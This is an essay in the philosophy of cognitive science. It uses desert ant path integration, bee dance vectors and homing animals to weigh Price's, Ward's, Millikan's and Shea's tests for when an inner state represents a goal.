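The psychologist James Gibson thought that theories of navigation put too much inside the animal because they overlooked how much information surrounds it. He described a route on land as a series of vistas, the regions visible from a given area, joined by transitions, in which a new vista comes into view round a corner or over a hill. An experiment by the psychologist Harry Heft gives some support to the importance of transitions. People who had watched a film of only the transitions along a route found their way along it better than those who had watched only the vistas, and nearly as well as those who had seen both.

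van Woerkum (2023), in *Animal navigation without mental representation*, extends this account to animals that do not navigate by sight, and replaces Gibson's terms with "segments", "shifts" and "sequences". Albatrosses fly hundreds of kilometres over an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, but it doesn't smell the same. Tiny drifting animals graze on algae and so cause the release of a fishy-smelling gas. Algae grow well above underwater mountains, where currents bring up nutrients, so there are lasting differences in smell between one region and another. For van Woerkum, a stretch in which the smell steadily grows stronger is a segment, a marked change in the pattern is a shift, and a bird can learn the sequence that leads to a feeding ground.

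The account also covers how an animal can head for something it cannot yet perceive. Someone standing by an apple tree may see it as a place to gather apples even if leaves hide the fruit, and climbing and reaching are parts of gathering them. In the same way, an animal that first learns the way to a nearby source of food may later treat that trip as the first part of a longer one. Van Woerkum concludes that the animal can settle its destination as it goes along, without needing to represent it before setting out.

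This explains a learned route rather well, but it has more difficulty where two routes cross. Suppose an albatross flies through the same patch of smell on its way to feed one day and on its way to its chick another day. The smell alone cannot explain why the bird turns left on the first day and right on the second. Van Woerkum could reply that the bird arrived by different sequences, or that it was hungry on only one of the days. Either reply may be correct, but each brings in a difference inside the bird, which has to keep some trace of how it arrived or what it needs.

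Desert ants are a harder case. Van Woerkum asks what a segment or a shift might be for a desert ant, and leaves the question open. On a bare salt flat, the ground and sky may look the same to an ant 10 metres from its nest as they do at 50 metres. During the trip, the sky can give the ant a direction and its own movement can give it a distance, but it has to add that information up and keep the result.

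### Adding up a journey

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up the directions and distances travelled. In *Desert ant navigation* (2003), the zoologist Rüdiger Wehner shows the track of an ant that wandered across a salt pan searching for food and then ran home in a nearly straight line. Ants of this species may forage more than a hundred metres from the nest. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), the ants judge direction from light in the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from the number of steps they take and the movement of the ground past their eyes.

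If the nest is at (0, 0) and coordinates give metres east, then metres north, an ant that has ended up 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest is at (30, 40), however winding its path was. The nest is then 30 metres west and 40 metres south of the ant, a direct distance of √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. The compass bearing home, measured clockwise from north, is 180 degrees plus the angle whose tangent is 30/40, or about 217 degrees, which is roughly south-west.

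Now suppose an experimenter picks up the ant just before it turns for home and carries it 20 metres east. The ant is at (50, 40), but it does not add those 20 metres to its total because it did not walk them. It runs 30 metres west and 40 metres south, as it would have without the move, and ends up at (20, 0), 20 metres east of the nest. Collett and colleagues treat this kind of error as a hallmark of path integration. It is better evidence of the mechanism than a successful return, because no smell or remembered view could have led the ant to that patch of empty ground.

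The rule for steering is to subtract the present position from the target:

movement needed = target − position

For home, the target is (0, 0), and (0, 0) − (30, 40) = (−30, −40). Subtracting from zero only reverses the signs, so the rule doesn't need a term for the target. An engineer could build a device that always moved to bring its running total back to zero, with no separate part to specify home.

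Such a device can also deal with obstacles, as long as it keeps adding up its movements. Wehner describes ants returning home that met barriers they had been able to cross on the way out. Suppose the ant from (30, 40) has covered half the distance and is at (15, 20) when a barrier forces it 10 metres west, to (5, 20). If it resumed its old course for the remaining 25 metres, it would finish at (−10, 0), 10 metres from the nest. If it has counted the steps along the barrier, the rule gives a displacement of (−5, −20), and a run of about 21 metres on a bearing of 194 degrees takes it home.

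One could describe the running total either as the ant's position relative to the nest, (30, 40), or as the nest's position relative to the ant, (−30, −40). Each step added in the first scheme is subtracted in the second. For a single fixed home the two schemes are equivalent, so watching an ant run home cannot show whether its brain records where the ant is or where the nest is.

### Why a feeder needs a stored vector

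An ant may also return to places where it has found food. Suppose it knows of two feeders, at (30, 40) and (−20, 10), and is now at (10, 10). The same rule gives three different answers.

| Destination | Target − position | Distance | Compass bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest, at (0, 0) | (−10, −10) | about 14 m | 225° |
| First feeder, at (30, 40) | (20, 30) | about 36 m | about 34° |
| Second feeder, at (−20, 10) | (−30, 0) | 30 m | 270° |

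The ant's position is the same in all three cases, so it cannot determine which way the ant goes. To reach the nest, the ant only has to reduce the total to zero. For the ant to reach a feeder, something must store the feeder's coordinates, or an equivalent, throughout the trip, because the subtraction has to be repeated whenever the ant is forced off course.

Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, built this difference into a simulated insect. The insect steers home using its compass and its running total. To find a feeder, it also uses a stored copy of the total from when it last found food there. If the feeder is at (30, 40), subtracting the copy makes an insect at the nest steer as if it were at (−30, −40), on the opposite side of the nest. The course that would take it home from that point takes it from the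 nest to the feeder. The simulated insect got home in all of 827 trials and reached the feeder in about 94 per cent of them. Le Moël and colleagues present the memory as a hypothesis and do not identify it with any known neuron.

Voegeli and colleagues tested whether real ants store such vectors. They trained ants to run along narrow channels to two feeders, A and B, 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest in directions 45 degrees apart. The channel walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. After ten training runs, each ant went to A, found no feeder there, and entered a new channel that led towards B on one side and away from it on the other. Of 60 ants, 40 first turned back on the side where B should have been. Of 17 ants that knew only feeder A, 8 first turned back on the left and 9 on the right.

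The first turns alone are fairly modest evidence, since a third of the trained ants went the other way. The search locations are more convincing. Seeing only a strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, so the researchers could predict when an ant would misjudge the distance from A to B. The ants' searches peaked closer to where these errors would place B than to its real position. We would expect this if the ants used stored vectors, and a smell or a landmark would not easily explain it.

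None of the ants had travelled directly from A to B before. In 2003, *Desert ant navigation* found no evidence that these ants could work out new routes between familiar sites. Researchers used to regard such shortcuts as a sign of a cognitive map, an inner layout of the whole area. Voegeli and colleagues argue that an ant needs only its running total and the vector for B. If an ant at A uses the vector for B, the difference between that vector and its running total gives it the shortcut.

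An animal following a remembered direction can appear to be heading for a stored place. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, sent bees on their way to a feeder through a tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees off course. On average, the bees then turned back towards where the feeder should have been. But after a 2-metre detour on a 12.4-metre trip, a bee would turn by 52 degrees to take the true shortcut and by 45 degrees to resume its original direction. Individual flights varied too widely to show which the bees were doing. *Wood ants learn the magnetic direction of a route* sets a stricter test, in which an ant has to keep facing the food from a point well away from the direct line to it.

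Something must also select which vector to use. Sometimes hunger may be enough. When researchers caught honeybees with full stomachs at a feeder and released them in an unfamiliar place, the bees flew in the direction that would normally have taken them home. Bees held for some hours until their stomachs were empty flew in the opposite direction, as if from the hive to the feeder. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) propose a model in which a separate motivation network activates individual memories in roughly this way. But hunger cannot determine the choice between two feeders that both offer food. Voegeli and colleagues suggest that each stored vector has a weight, and that the weight for A falls as the ant searches there without success, until the ant switches to the vector for B.

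### Whether the ant represents where home is

The philosopher Tyler Burge has argued that an ant's reliable return does not show that it represents where home is. In Lande's summary, the ant registers the stress on its joints as it walks and the pattern of polarised light on its eyes. When it has found food, it turns until the pattern is right, walks until its joints have undergone enough stress, and begins to circle. It can do all this without any idea of where home is. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, according to Lande, takes the contrary view. For Gallistel, a brain process represents something in the world if it corresponds to it systematically and the animal's behaviour depends on that correspondence. The ant's running total corresponds in this way to its position.

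If the claim is only about reliability, Burge is right. The children found the matzo and bacteria find food, and we don't need to suppose that either had a record of where its target was. Such a method would still work without a record, however reliable it became.

But path integration provides other evidence besides reliability. The summary of Burge's argument makes it sound as though the ant sets its direction once and then walks a fixed amount, but an ant that did this would miss the nest after going round a barrier. Burge could add that the ant keeps updating its total, but then it is hard to say what the ant is totalling. It can't be stress on the joints, because the ant also measures distance by the movement of the ground past its eyes, and it has compasses that do not depend on light. The common feature of these cues is that they carry information about distance and direction. This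 seems a good reason to say, with Gallistel, that the ant has a descriptive state concerning its position relative to the nest. Because the two schemes are equivalent, one could just as well say that the state concerns the nest's position relative to the ant.

The ant need not also have a state that stands for home as its goal, because a total that it tends to reduce to zero would explain the same behaviour. Some of the ants' mistakes make this simpler explanation attractive. If an experimenter moves a desert ant from a feeder to the entrance of its nest, amid the nest's smell and its passing nestmates, the ant runs off in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder instead of going in. Voegeli and colleagues report that the total returns to zero only once the ant is inside the nest.

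Someone who thinks that the ant represents home can say that it has a false record of where home is. An animal looking for its home would still be surprising if it ignored it on the doorstep, but the ant may have a good reason to do so. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) explain in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* that an ant that is still far from home by its own reckoning does not follow the smell of a nest, which keeps it out of other colonies' nests along the way. They also found that a vector from a foraging trip suppresses the response to the smell, but a vector built up while searching for a lost nest does not. The ant's behaviour is therefore more complicated than a single rule for reducing a number to zero, though a few such rules might be enough to account for it.

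Another result suggests that desert ants have no separate target for home. Researchers repeatedly moved ants from a feeder to a nearby release point and made them return to the nest from there, so that the direction back was no longer the reverse of the direction out. The ants adjusted their outbound and homebound vectors together, and each always remained the exact reverse of the other.

Bumblebees may be different. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) let bees walk to a feeder under polarised light for three days, then turned the light by 90 degrees. The bees first tried to go home along the old axis, but switched to the correct one over repeated trips. The researchers then carried 13 of these bees from the hive entrance straight to the feeder, so they had no outward journey to add up. With a total of zero, the homing rule gives no direction,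 and a bee that relied on it should have searched for the hive around the feeder. Instead the bees ran in straight lines, mostly along the correct axis, so they must have stored a vector for the way home. If this vector only sends a bee in one direction whenever it is at that feeder, it is closer to a trigger than to a representation of home.

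## Asking whether the goal changes from one occasion to the next

An ant that knows of two feeders needs something to determine which one it is heading for, whereas an ant going home may only have to reduce a total to zero. In the chapter "Learning and Wanting", Price bases a general test for represented goals on this sort of contrast. The version below follows Ward's account, which quotes Price at the main steps. Price calls directive content "imperative" content.

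### The argument in steps

1. We may say that a state has a certain content only if this helps to explain the behaviour that the state produces.
2. The explanation has to show why the behaviour was appropriate. If the content is a goal, it does so by showing that the system produced the behaviour in order to achieve that goal.
3. If a movement serves the same function on every occasion, that function is enough to show why the movement was appropriate.
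4. If the function of a movement varies, no single function can show this. We have to mention the goal that the movement served this time, and the fact that the system represented that goal.
5. A goal therefore needs representing only where the function of a movement varies from one occasion to another.

The first premise is much the same demand that Ramsey made of any proposed representation. Because of this premise, the conclusion is about when we have reason to ascribe a represented goal to an animal, not about when the animal has one.

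The second premise is more controversial. The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented some colour-blind animals called kimu, which live among predators called snorf. A mutation gives some kimu an enjoyable brain state in response to red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climbers are out of the valley at dawn, when the snorf hunt there.

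Price takes the kimu's brain state to be about the absence of snorf rather than about red, because avoiding a predator is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers several replies. Wanting to watch the sun is reason enough to climb a hill. Price's answer also makes it hard to understand why a kimu would walk eagerly into a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag there. And scientists who study perception may be trying to explain how an animal manages to do what it does, rather than to show that its behaviour makes sense.

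The last reply matters most for navigation. Someone could accept that content must help explain behaviour, but want it to explain how an animal keeps reaching its destination, whether or not going there is appropriate. Ward takes roughly this view, which leads to a different test.

### The heart, the arm, the navigator and the bee

The heart is the simplest case. The movement of the blood always has the same function, and that function is enough to explain why the movement is appropriate. Positing a command from the heart to the blood would add nothing to the explanation.

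Raising an arm has no such constant function. A person may do it to wave to a friend or to keep the sun out of their eyes. We need to know what they were trying to do on a given occasion to see why raising an arm was appropriate.

The birthplace navigator is like the heart in this respect. Its movements vary, but they all serve to take the animal home, so Price concludes that it has no "goal that needs to be represented".

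The bee dance is like the arm. The dance affects a mechanism that controls the follower's flight, and the same flight movements can take the follower to different places, depending on the wind. Suppose a bee flies at 8 metres a second through the air, and on some days a wind of 6 metres a second blows towards the east.

| Patch the dance indicates | Wind | Heading the bee must hold | Flying time |
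|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m north | none | north | 100 s |
| 1,000 m away, 37° east of north | 6 m/s towards the east | north | 100 s |
| 800 m north | 6 m/s towards the east | about 49° west of north | about 151 s |

If the bee heads north for 100 seconds, it reaches the northern patch on a still day and the other patch on a windy one. Someone who knew only how the bee had moved its wings could not tell which patch it was trying to reach. The table also shows the bee reaching the northern patch by two different headings. Ward is interested in that kind of variation, while Price is interested in how one heading can be used to reach two destinations.

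Whether the navigator has a fixed goal depends on which system we mean. A fish that swims home to breed also swims to find food and escape predators, so a single stroke of its tail may serve any of these ends. Price's claim is about the navigational system, whose movements always serve to bring the animal home. If we consider the whole fish, or whatever controls its tail, the function of the movements varies, and something in the fish may have to represent going home as opposed to feeding. Anyone who calls a system fixed-goal should therefore say whether they mean the animal or one mechanism inside it.

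### A movement with several functions and nothing inside to match

Ward finds several possible tests in the chapter. Under the simplest, a state represents a goal if the mechanism that responds to it selects the system's physical movements and those movements serve different functions on different occasions.

Ward objects that the second condition has nothing to do with what is inside the system. A bacterium's flagellum may move it towards food, towards light or away from danger. If a movement that serves different functions must involve represented goals, then representations control the flagellum, however simple the cell. But a system could surely make one movement for several purposes without representing any of them. Similarly, people raise their arms both to wave and to block the sun, but we learn nothing from this about the states of the motor system that move the arm, so it would be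 odd to conclude that those states are representations.

If a behaviour's function varies from one occasion to the next, that may be a good reason to look for a represented goal, but it doesn't show where the goal is represented. A hammer's blows, for example, drive in nails on one day and crack nuts on another, and we explain each blow by what the person holding the hammer wanted.

Price could reply that the bacterium fails the first condition, because nothing in it selects a movement to suit a purpose. Suppose that food, light and danger all affect the flagellum through one chemical, which delays the next tumble whenever conditions are improving. Then nothing in the cell distinguishes a run towards food from a run towards light. Price could also say that the movement has a single function, to take the cell somewhere better. This is plausible, but it is risky for Price, because we could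 equally say that all the bees' flights have a single function, to get nectar.

### Requiring a different state for each function

Price also says that the function of a movement must vary "depending on its causal origin". Ward suggests this may be a third condition. The state must be one of several that can prompt the same movement, and the movement's function must depend on which state prompted it. The bees meet this condition, because different dances can lead to the same northward heading, one when the goal is the northern patch and another when the goal is the other patch, but the bacterium with a single chemical does not.

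The added condition makes the test depend on what is inside the system, which was the point of Ward's objection. Some very simple systems may still pass. A bacterium might have one receptor for sugar and another for light, each able to prolong a run. The function of the run would then depend on which receptor had prompted it. To exclude this bacterium, Price would have to argue that it does not select its movements in the required sense.

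Ward has a different objection to the third condition, which is that whether one state represents a goal shouldn't depend on whether other states can cause the same movement. Suppose a mutation leaves the bees in a colony able to perform and follow only the dance for the northern patch, but that dance still affects them exactly as before. They correct for the wind as well as before and arrive as often. On this reading of Price, the dance nevertheless no longer represents a goal, because the bees have lost their other dances.

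The best reply is probably that explanations often depend on a contrast. When a bee could have gone to either of two patches, we can ask why it went to one *rather than* the other, and the answer is that it followed one dance rather than another. We can't ask that question about a bee that can go to only one patch. We might ask why bees of this kind go there at all, but the answer would be about their evolution rather than anything that happened in the hive that morning. A signal that can take only one form also carries no information about where to go.

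This explains why the other dances matter to Price, but it does not fully answer Ward. Even the mutant bees sometimes follow the dance and sometimes stay at home, so there is still a contrast between its presence and its absence. The explanation of why a bee turned into the wind when it did also seems to involve the patch as much as before the mutation.

### Working out which movement will serve

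Later in the chapter, Price writes that a system can represent goals only if it can perform a certain form of inference, in which it selects a physical response that will, in the circumstances, realise one of a range of possible behaviours. For a bee, the physical response would be a way of moving its wings, and the behaviour might be flying to a particular patch. To set its heading, the bee has to combine information from the dance with information about the wind. This presumably does not require conscious reasoning, and a mechanism that corrected the course for drift might be enough.

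Price's version of the test deals best with the bacterium, which doesn't work out which movement would take it to food in the present conditions. It also makes a system's inner workings central. Ward notes that it sounds much like Ward's own test if the "range of possible behaviours" consists of different ways to reach one outcome. But the range could instead consist of flights to different places, and then Price would still be requiring a goal that varies.

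But requiring inference makes the birthplace navigator look more like the bee. A fish that combines the direction of its home with the direction of the current is solving the same problem as a bee in a crosswind, except that one of the fish's inputs never changes. If inference makes the bee's destination a represented goal, it is hard to see why the fish's destination should not be one too. Price can answer that the constant function already explains the fish's movements, but that answer relies on the third premise of the original argument, not on inference.

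### Whether the bees' flights have one function or many

According to Price, the dance system serves a single need, for nectar, but the specific function of each flight is to take the bee to a particular location. Ward raises in passing the question of whether all the flights have the same function. This is a serious doubt because, if their function is always to get nectar, the third premise applies to the bees as it does to the heart, and the bees don't need to represent a goal.

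As with the homing animal, whose arrival leads to mating and then to offspring, it is hard to say which effect in the chain is the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where it finds better summer pasture, stays healthier and has more young. Natural selection favoured the gene because of all these effects. A bee's flight likewise takes it to a patch, where it collects nectar, which helps to feed the colony. Only the first effect, reaching a particular patch, differs from flight to flight.

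Price argues in *Determinate functions* (1998), and again in the book, that each trait has one correct function, and offers principles for identifying it. The philosopher Berent Enç agreed that theories of this kind need determinate functions but doubted that Price had established them. The test for represented goals depends heavily on this dispute, because without a principled way to choose a link in the chain, an investigator could count the bees' flights as having one function or many and get whichever answer they preferred.

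Millikan's account of functions gives Price some support. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism that matches its colour to its surroundings. Millikan holds that each colouring the mechanism produces also has a function, and that even a unique state can have one if a mechanism produces it in the right way. A desire to climb Mount Everest backwards could have a function, although evolution never favoured doing so. A flight to a patch that came into flower yesterday could therefore have the function of reaching that patch. But Millikan also says that all the chameleon's colourings have the same function, concealment, and someone could likewise say that all the bees' flights have the same function, getting nectar. The account shows that a flight can have a specific function, but not that this is the function to count when asking whether the goal changes.

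Whatever standard Price chooses must also apply to the navigator. Suppose two fish of the same species hatch in different streams, and each returns to its own. Selection favoured a mechanism that takes a fish to wherever it hatched, much as it favoured bees that fly to wherever the dance indicates. Each mechanism has one general function, which covers many specific destinations. The remaining difference is that a bee may have many destinations in its life, while a fish has only one birthplace.

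This difference matters in practice because a bee's destination, unlike a fish's, must be easy to change. It is less clear that the difference should decide whether a state stands for the destination. A thermostat works the same way whether its owner adjusts the dial every evening or never touches it. If it doesn't represent a temperature when left alone, frequent adjustment won't make it do so.

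The bees' needs are also more varied than Price's description suggests. *How Animals Communicate* notes that waggle dances most often signal food, but under special conditions bees also use them for other things the colony requires. A new nesting site is the best-known example. The function of a flight to a possible nest is not to get nectar, so the flights' functions vary even if we describe them by the needs they serve.

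This supports the claim that bees' goals vary, but the location indicated by the dance might not distinguish those goals. A dance for a hollow tree 800 metres to the north and a dance for clover in the same place could indicate the same distance and direction. Something else, such as the smell of nectar on the dancer or the condition of the colony, would have to determine whether a bee following the dance went to collect food or to inspect a nest site. To show that the bee represents what it is going there for, an investigator would have to look for that difference.

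### The dance as both a report and a direction

If the bees always want nectar, the dance may only report where the nectar is. Millikan thinks it is also an instruction to go there. She calls states that both describe and instruct pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. In her view they are more than a description and an instruction joined together, because they are more primitive than either.

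Her reason is that an animal can't use a pure description unless it also has goals, or a pure goal unless it also has information, so it would need a way to combine the two. For example, a person who wants milk and believes that the shop sells it can infer that they should go to the shop. A pushmi-pullyu representation makes this step unnecessary. When the nectar's location changes, the dance changes, which directly changes where the bees fly.

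Millikan and Price therefore agree that the dance has directive content, but Price regards the ability to represent goals as more sophisticated than the ability to signal that something is the case. Millikan regards the dance as a simple sort of representation, which an animal could follow without being able to represent a goal separately from a fact. They also have different inferences in mind. Price requires the animal to combine a destination with information about conditions on the way, as in correcting a course for the wind. Millikan says the bee can do without an inference about whether the destination is worth visiting.

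Some evidence suggests that a bee that follows a dance does more than respond to it. Millikan, drawing on work by Randy Gallistel, reports that the dance may cause the bee to mark the nectar's location on an inner map. Bees also ignore a dance that indicates a place where they have found a large body of water. So a bee apparently compares the dance with what it has already learned, as one might check a report that could be false.

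This does not refute Millikan's reading. A bee could ignore such dances because a simple rule stops it from marking nectar on water, without having a separate desire for nectar. She argues that the mark on the map would be a pushmi-pullyu representation as long as the bee used it only to fly to the place and collect nectar. If the bee could also use the mark for another purpose, such as working out where it was after being moved, there would be better reason to treat the mark as a description that the bee can combine with different goals.

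### Whether every representation would face both ways

The pushmi-pullyu account is attractive partly because it seems to explain where goals come from. On this account, simple animals have states that both describe the world and direct behaviour, and the two kinds of content separated in more complex animals. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the theory behind the account does not allow them to separate.

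Millikan's theory explains representation by the functions of a sender, which produces a state, and a receiver, which responds to it. The state's descriptive content is the condition we have to mention in the simplest explanation of the receiver's past successes. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers hide. Hiding has been useful because danger was near, so the slap means that danger is near. A state also has directive content if its function is to make the receiver do something, as the slap's function is to make other beavers hide.

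Every receiver has something it is supposed to do, and in every case some condition explains its past successes. Artiga concludes that every representation must have both descriptive and directive content. The order "Close the door!" is a standard example of a pure direction, but on this theory it would also describe the door as open, since the listener can carry it out only if the door is open. The account therefore implies that there are no pure goals, though it was supposed to explain how they arose.

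One reply is to exclude conditions that are always present. Millikan already holds that a state does not represent gravity merely because the animal needs gravity, since descriptive content has to vary with the state. This reply doesn't help with the door, because the required condition changes with the order. The order "Close the window!" requires an open window.

The philosopher David Papineau suggests another reply, that a state loses its directive content when it is no longer tied to any particular behaviour. Suppose that some beavers hide when they hear the slap, while others guard the burrow or attack, and a few stop to consider what to do. Then the slap might only inform them of danger. Artiga answers that we can identify danger as what the slap means only by considering which responses have been useful in the past. The slap still has a set of effects it is supposed to have, even if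 a broad one. That is true, but it is doubtful whether a list that includes hiding, attacking and stopping to think amounts to a direction. Artiga allows that the directive content may be much less definite in such a case.

A defender could also say that only basic representations both describe and direct. Artiga replies that the defender would then have to find an objective feature that separates basic representations from the rest and explains why their content differs. Simplicity isn't enough, because Millikan thinks some human language does both too. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and directing a child to do the same.

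Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, writes that representations may have descriptive content, directive content or both. If Artiga is right, Millikan's theory implies that every representation has both. The bee dance might still have both kinds of content, but calling it a pushmi-pullyu representation would not distinguish it from any other representation under the theory, and would not be evidence that bees have an unusual ability to represent goals.

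Price's test could repair part of the theory. Artiga describes a salamander that looks for food less when it smells a snake. The state that causes this always has the function of protecting the salamander from predators, so under Price's test there is no need to give it directive content. If the functions of the bees' flights vary, the dance would have both directive and descriptive content, and the theory would no longer imply that every representation has both. The theory still wouldn't allow for a pure goal, because any state that passed Price's test would also have a condition that explained its past successes. To show that a bee has a goal separate from its information about the nectar, an experimenter would need to change one without changing the other, for instance by making the nectar worthless to a bee that still remembered its location.

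## Asking whether one state can reach its outcome in different ways

Price sees a reason to posit a represented goal only where the goal changes from one occasion to the next. For Ward, a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to that outcome and that same state could do so through different behaviours. Such a state is decouplable because it does not depend on any one behaviour to bring about its outcome.

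The idea comes from theories of perception. A plate looks round from the side as well as from above, although the pattern of light reaching the eye is quite different. Tyler Burge, the philosopher who doubts that desert ants represent home, thinks perceptual representation goes together with such constancies. Ward takes the general lesson to be that representations help explain how something stays the same while other things vary. In perception, an inner state stays the same while the stimulation varies, and in action, the outcome stays the same while the behaviour varies.

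### What the test requires

When a monkey picks up objects of different shapes and textures, activity in its premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare movements, can lead it to grasp with different combinations of fingers and from different starting positions. Later stages of processing adjust the grip if the object is slippery or awkward. A list of muscle contractions would explain any one grasp, but not why the monkey succeeds with so many objects. Ward thinks that describing the premotor activity as representing grasping helps explain this success.

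The same reasoning applies to a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner. They might buy it at the grocery store or the farmers' market, ask a neighbour for it, or pick it from the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. The intention explains why they would probably get the ingredient in any of these circumstances.

Outcomes and behaviours can be more or less general. Buying a train ticket is an outcome that someone can reach by going to the ticket office, paying online or handing cash to the conductor. Grasping is an outcome of finger movements, but it is also one of the behaviours a monkey might use to get food. An investigator therefore has to say which outcome a state is supposed to represent before asking how many ways the state can reach it.

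A state passes the test if it could reach its outcome in different ways, even if it never does. For example, a state in someone's brain might always have made them grasp in exactly the same way, but would make them use other fingers if they lost one, or move the arm along another path if something blocked it. An investigator who watches only what a system normally does could therefore miss a represented goal.

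A state makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome, roughly, when small changes to the state would produce small changes in the outcome. Ward takes this idea from the philosopher James Woodward's work on causation and uses it to exclude states that contribute to many outcomes without being specific to any of them. For example, some states of the cerebellum keep the body balanced, which people need in order to throw a ball. These states do not represent throwing a ball, because they would help in the same way with reaching for a shelf.

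### States that have only one way

A spinal motoneuron is a nerve cell that connects the spinal cord to a muscle. When it fires, it releases a chemical that makes the muscle more likely to contract. It has no other way to make the muscle contract, so Ward considers its firing a trigger and not a command that represents contraction. The heart fails this test for the same reason, because it can circulate nutrients only by contracting to pump blood.

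The Watt governor is a more interesting case because it regulates something. When the steam engine speeds up, the governor's spinning arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine. Philosophers have mostly debated whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, which would make it a descriptive representation. Ward considers whether the angle might also be a directive representation of how far the valve should open, and concludes that it is not. The arms can move the valve only through the parts that join them to it. With those parts disconnected, the arms would still swing outwards, but the valve would not move.

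### The navigator and the bees

Ward thinks that the birthplace navigator could represent its goal, even though the goal never changes. An animal might have an inner state that, whenever it is active, produces the behaviour needed at that moment to head for the birthplace. The state makes the animal swim in water and fly in air. Saying that the state represents the birthplace would help explain how the animal keeps getting there.

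This verdict depends on there being one such state. Another animal might swim home using one mechanism and fly home using another that shares nothing with it. The two animals could follow identical paths, but only the first would have a state that reaches the outcome in different ways. So we cannot apply the test by observing behaviour alone, as we should expect if representation depends on a system's inner workings.

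The bee dance also passes this test, because one dance can prompt whatever flight the wind requires. Price requires a represented goal to explain why a behaviour was appropriate, and Ward can meet that requirement too. A bee was right to turn into the wind because the dance represented a certain patch, and turning into the wind was the way to reach it that day. This explanation does not mention any other patch, and a similar one would work for an animal with only one destination.

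### Similar conditions in other theories

Beckermann (1988), in *Why tropistic systems are not genuine intentional systems*, proposed a related condition for wants. In a passage that Ward quotes, he says we can ascribe wants to a system only if it behaves in ways apt to bring about a goal state in a variety of situations, and does not behave the same way in all of them. Price presents part of her own account as a version of Beckermann's that appeals to functions.

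Beckermann's condition applies to a whole system, whereas Ward's test applies to a single state. The delivery robot that reaches its loading bay by turning left at red markers and right at blue ones meets Beckermann's condition, because it behaves differently in different situations and each turn helps bring it to the bay. But it would fail Ward's test, because each marker triggers its own response and no single state prompts both turns for the sake of reaching the bay.

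The philosopher Kim Sterelny uses the term "response breadth" for an organism's ability to respond in many ways to something it has registered. This resembles Ward's test, but Sterelny was mainly interested in beliefs. Someone who believes that there is a river ahead might go there to drink, cross it or turn back, depending on what they want. The belief can lead to many behaviours with different outcomes, whereas an intention to reach the river can lead to many behaviours with the same outcome. To tell a directive state from a descriptive one, we therefore have to check whether the behaviours it can cause have the same outcome, as well as how many there are.

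Butlin considered one-many independence, the condition that whatever uses a representation must be able to respond to it in more than one way. He rejected it because of cases like the silk tree, which folds its leaves at night and opens them in the day. A chemical acts on the joint at the base of each leaf to close it. Butlin imagined a tree that can also make a second chemical, which blocks the first and keeps the leaves open. The joint would then respond to the first chemical in two ways, by closing the leaf or leaving it open, but we would have no better reason than before to call that chemical a representation.

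The imaginary tree is not a counterexample to Ward's test, because staying open is not another way of closing. A harder case would be a tree with two quite different ways of folding its leaves, one for dry weather and one for wet, and a single chemical that started whichever would work. If more of the chemical also made the leaves fold further, the chemical would seem to pass the test. Some people would then say that the chemical represents folded leaves, while others would reject the test.

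Butlin's own proposal, which would probably deal with this tree, is that the mechanism that responds to a representation should be separate from the one that generates the behaviour. Some ants, for example, rush towards the source of a chemical alarm signal. They also turn and run for many other reasons, so the mechanism for running does not depend on the one that detects the alarm. In the real silk tree, by contrast, the channels that respond to the chemical are part of the joint that moves the leaf. Butlin offers this separation as a possible sufficient condition for representation, but admits that it is difficult to apply to the brain, where it is often unclear which behaviour a state causes.

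### Shea's account of directive content

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) doesn't require a state to have several ways of reaching its outcome. He begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that have become stable because they helped its ancestors reproduce, brought it rewards or kept it alive. An inner state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C helps explain how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must depend on the state's connection with C itself, not with something that merely accompanies C.

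Suppose an animal has one state for getting sugar and another for moving its right hand to a certain position. Getting sugar is a task function, and moving the hand is a means to it. Shea counts both states as directive, even if the second can produce only one movement. The flexibility that matters to him is that of the whole system. A state that could produce only one movement in one way would be a trigger on Ward's test.

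Shea objects that Price's account leaves out motor programs, the states that direct particular movements. He reads her as saying that a state has directive content only if it was selected to produce an outcome through a range of behaviours. Motor programs are an important part of how psychologists explain behaviour, so an account that gives them no directive content seems to lose part of the explanation. The objection also applies to Ward's test, which is very close to Price's condition.

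The loss is probably smaller than it looks. A program for holding the right arm out horizontally would have to cause different contractions depending on where the arm started, so it could pass Ward's test. Shea also points out that other parts of the motor system respond to such a program by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis before the arm rises. They use the program as a sign that the arm is about to rise, which gives it descriptive content as well. Only programs that produce one fixed movement by one fixed route clearly fail Ward's test. A causal description of that route leaves little unexplained, unless some other process uses the program as information.

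### How finely to divide behaviour

The most serious difficulty for the test is saying when two behaviours are different. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, so one could say it has many ways of causing a contraction, one for each junction. One could also say that a heart beating 80 times a minute is behaving differently from one beating 90 times a minute. If we divide behaviour this finely, every directive state will represent something.

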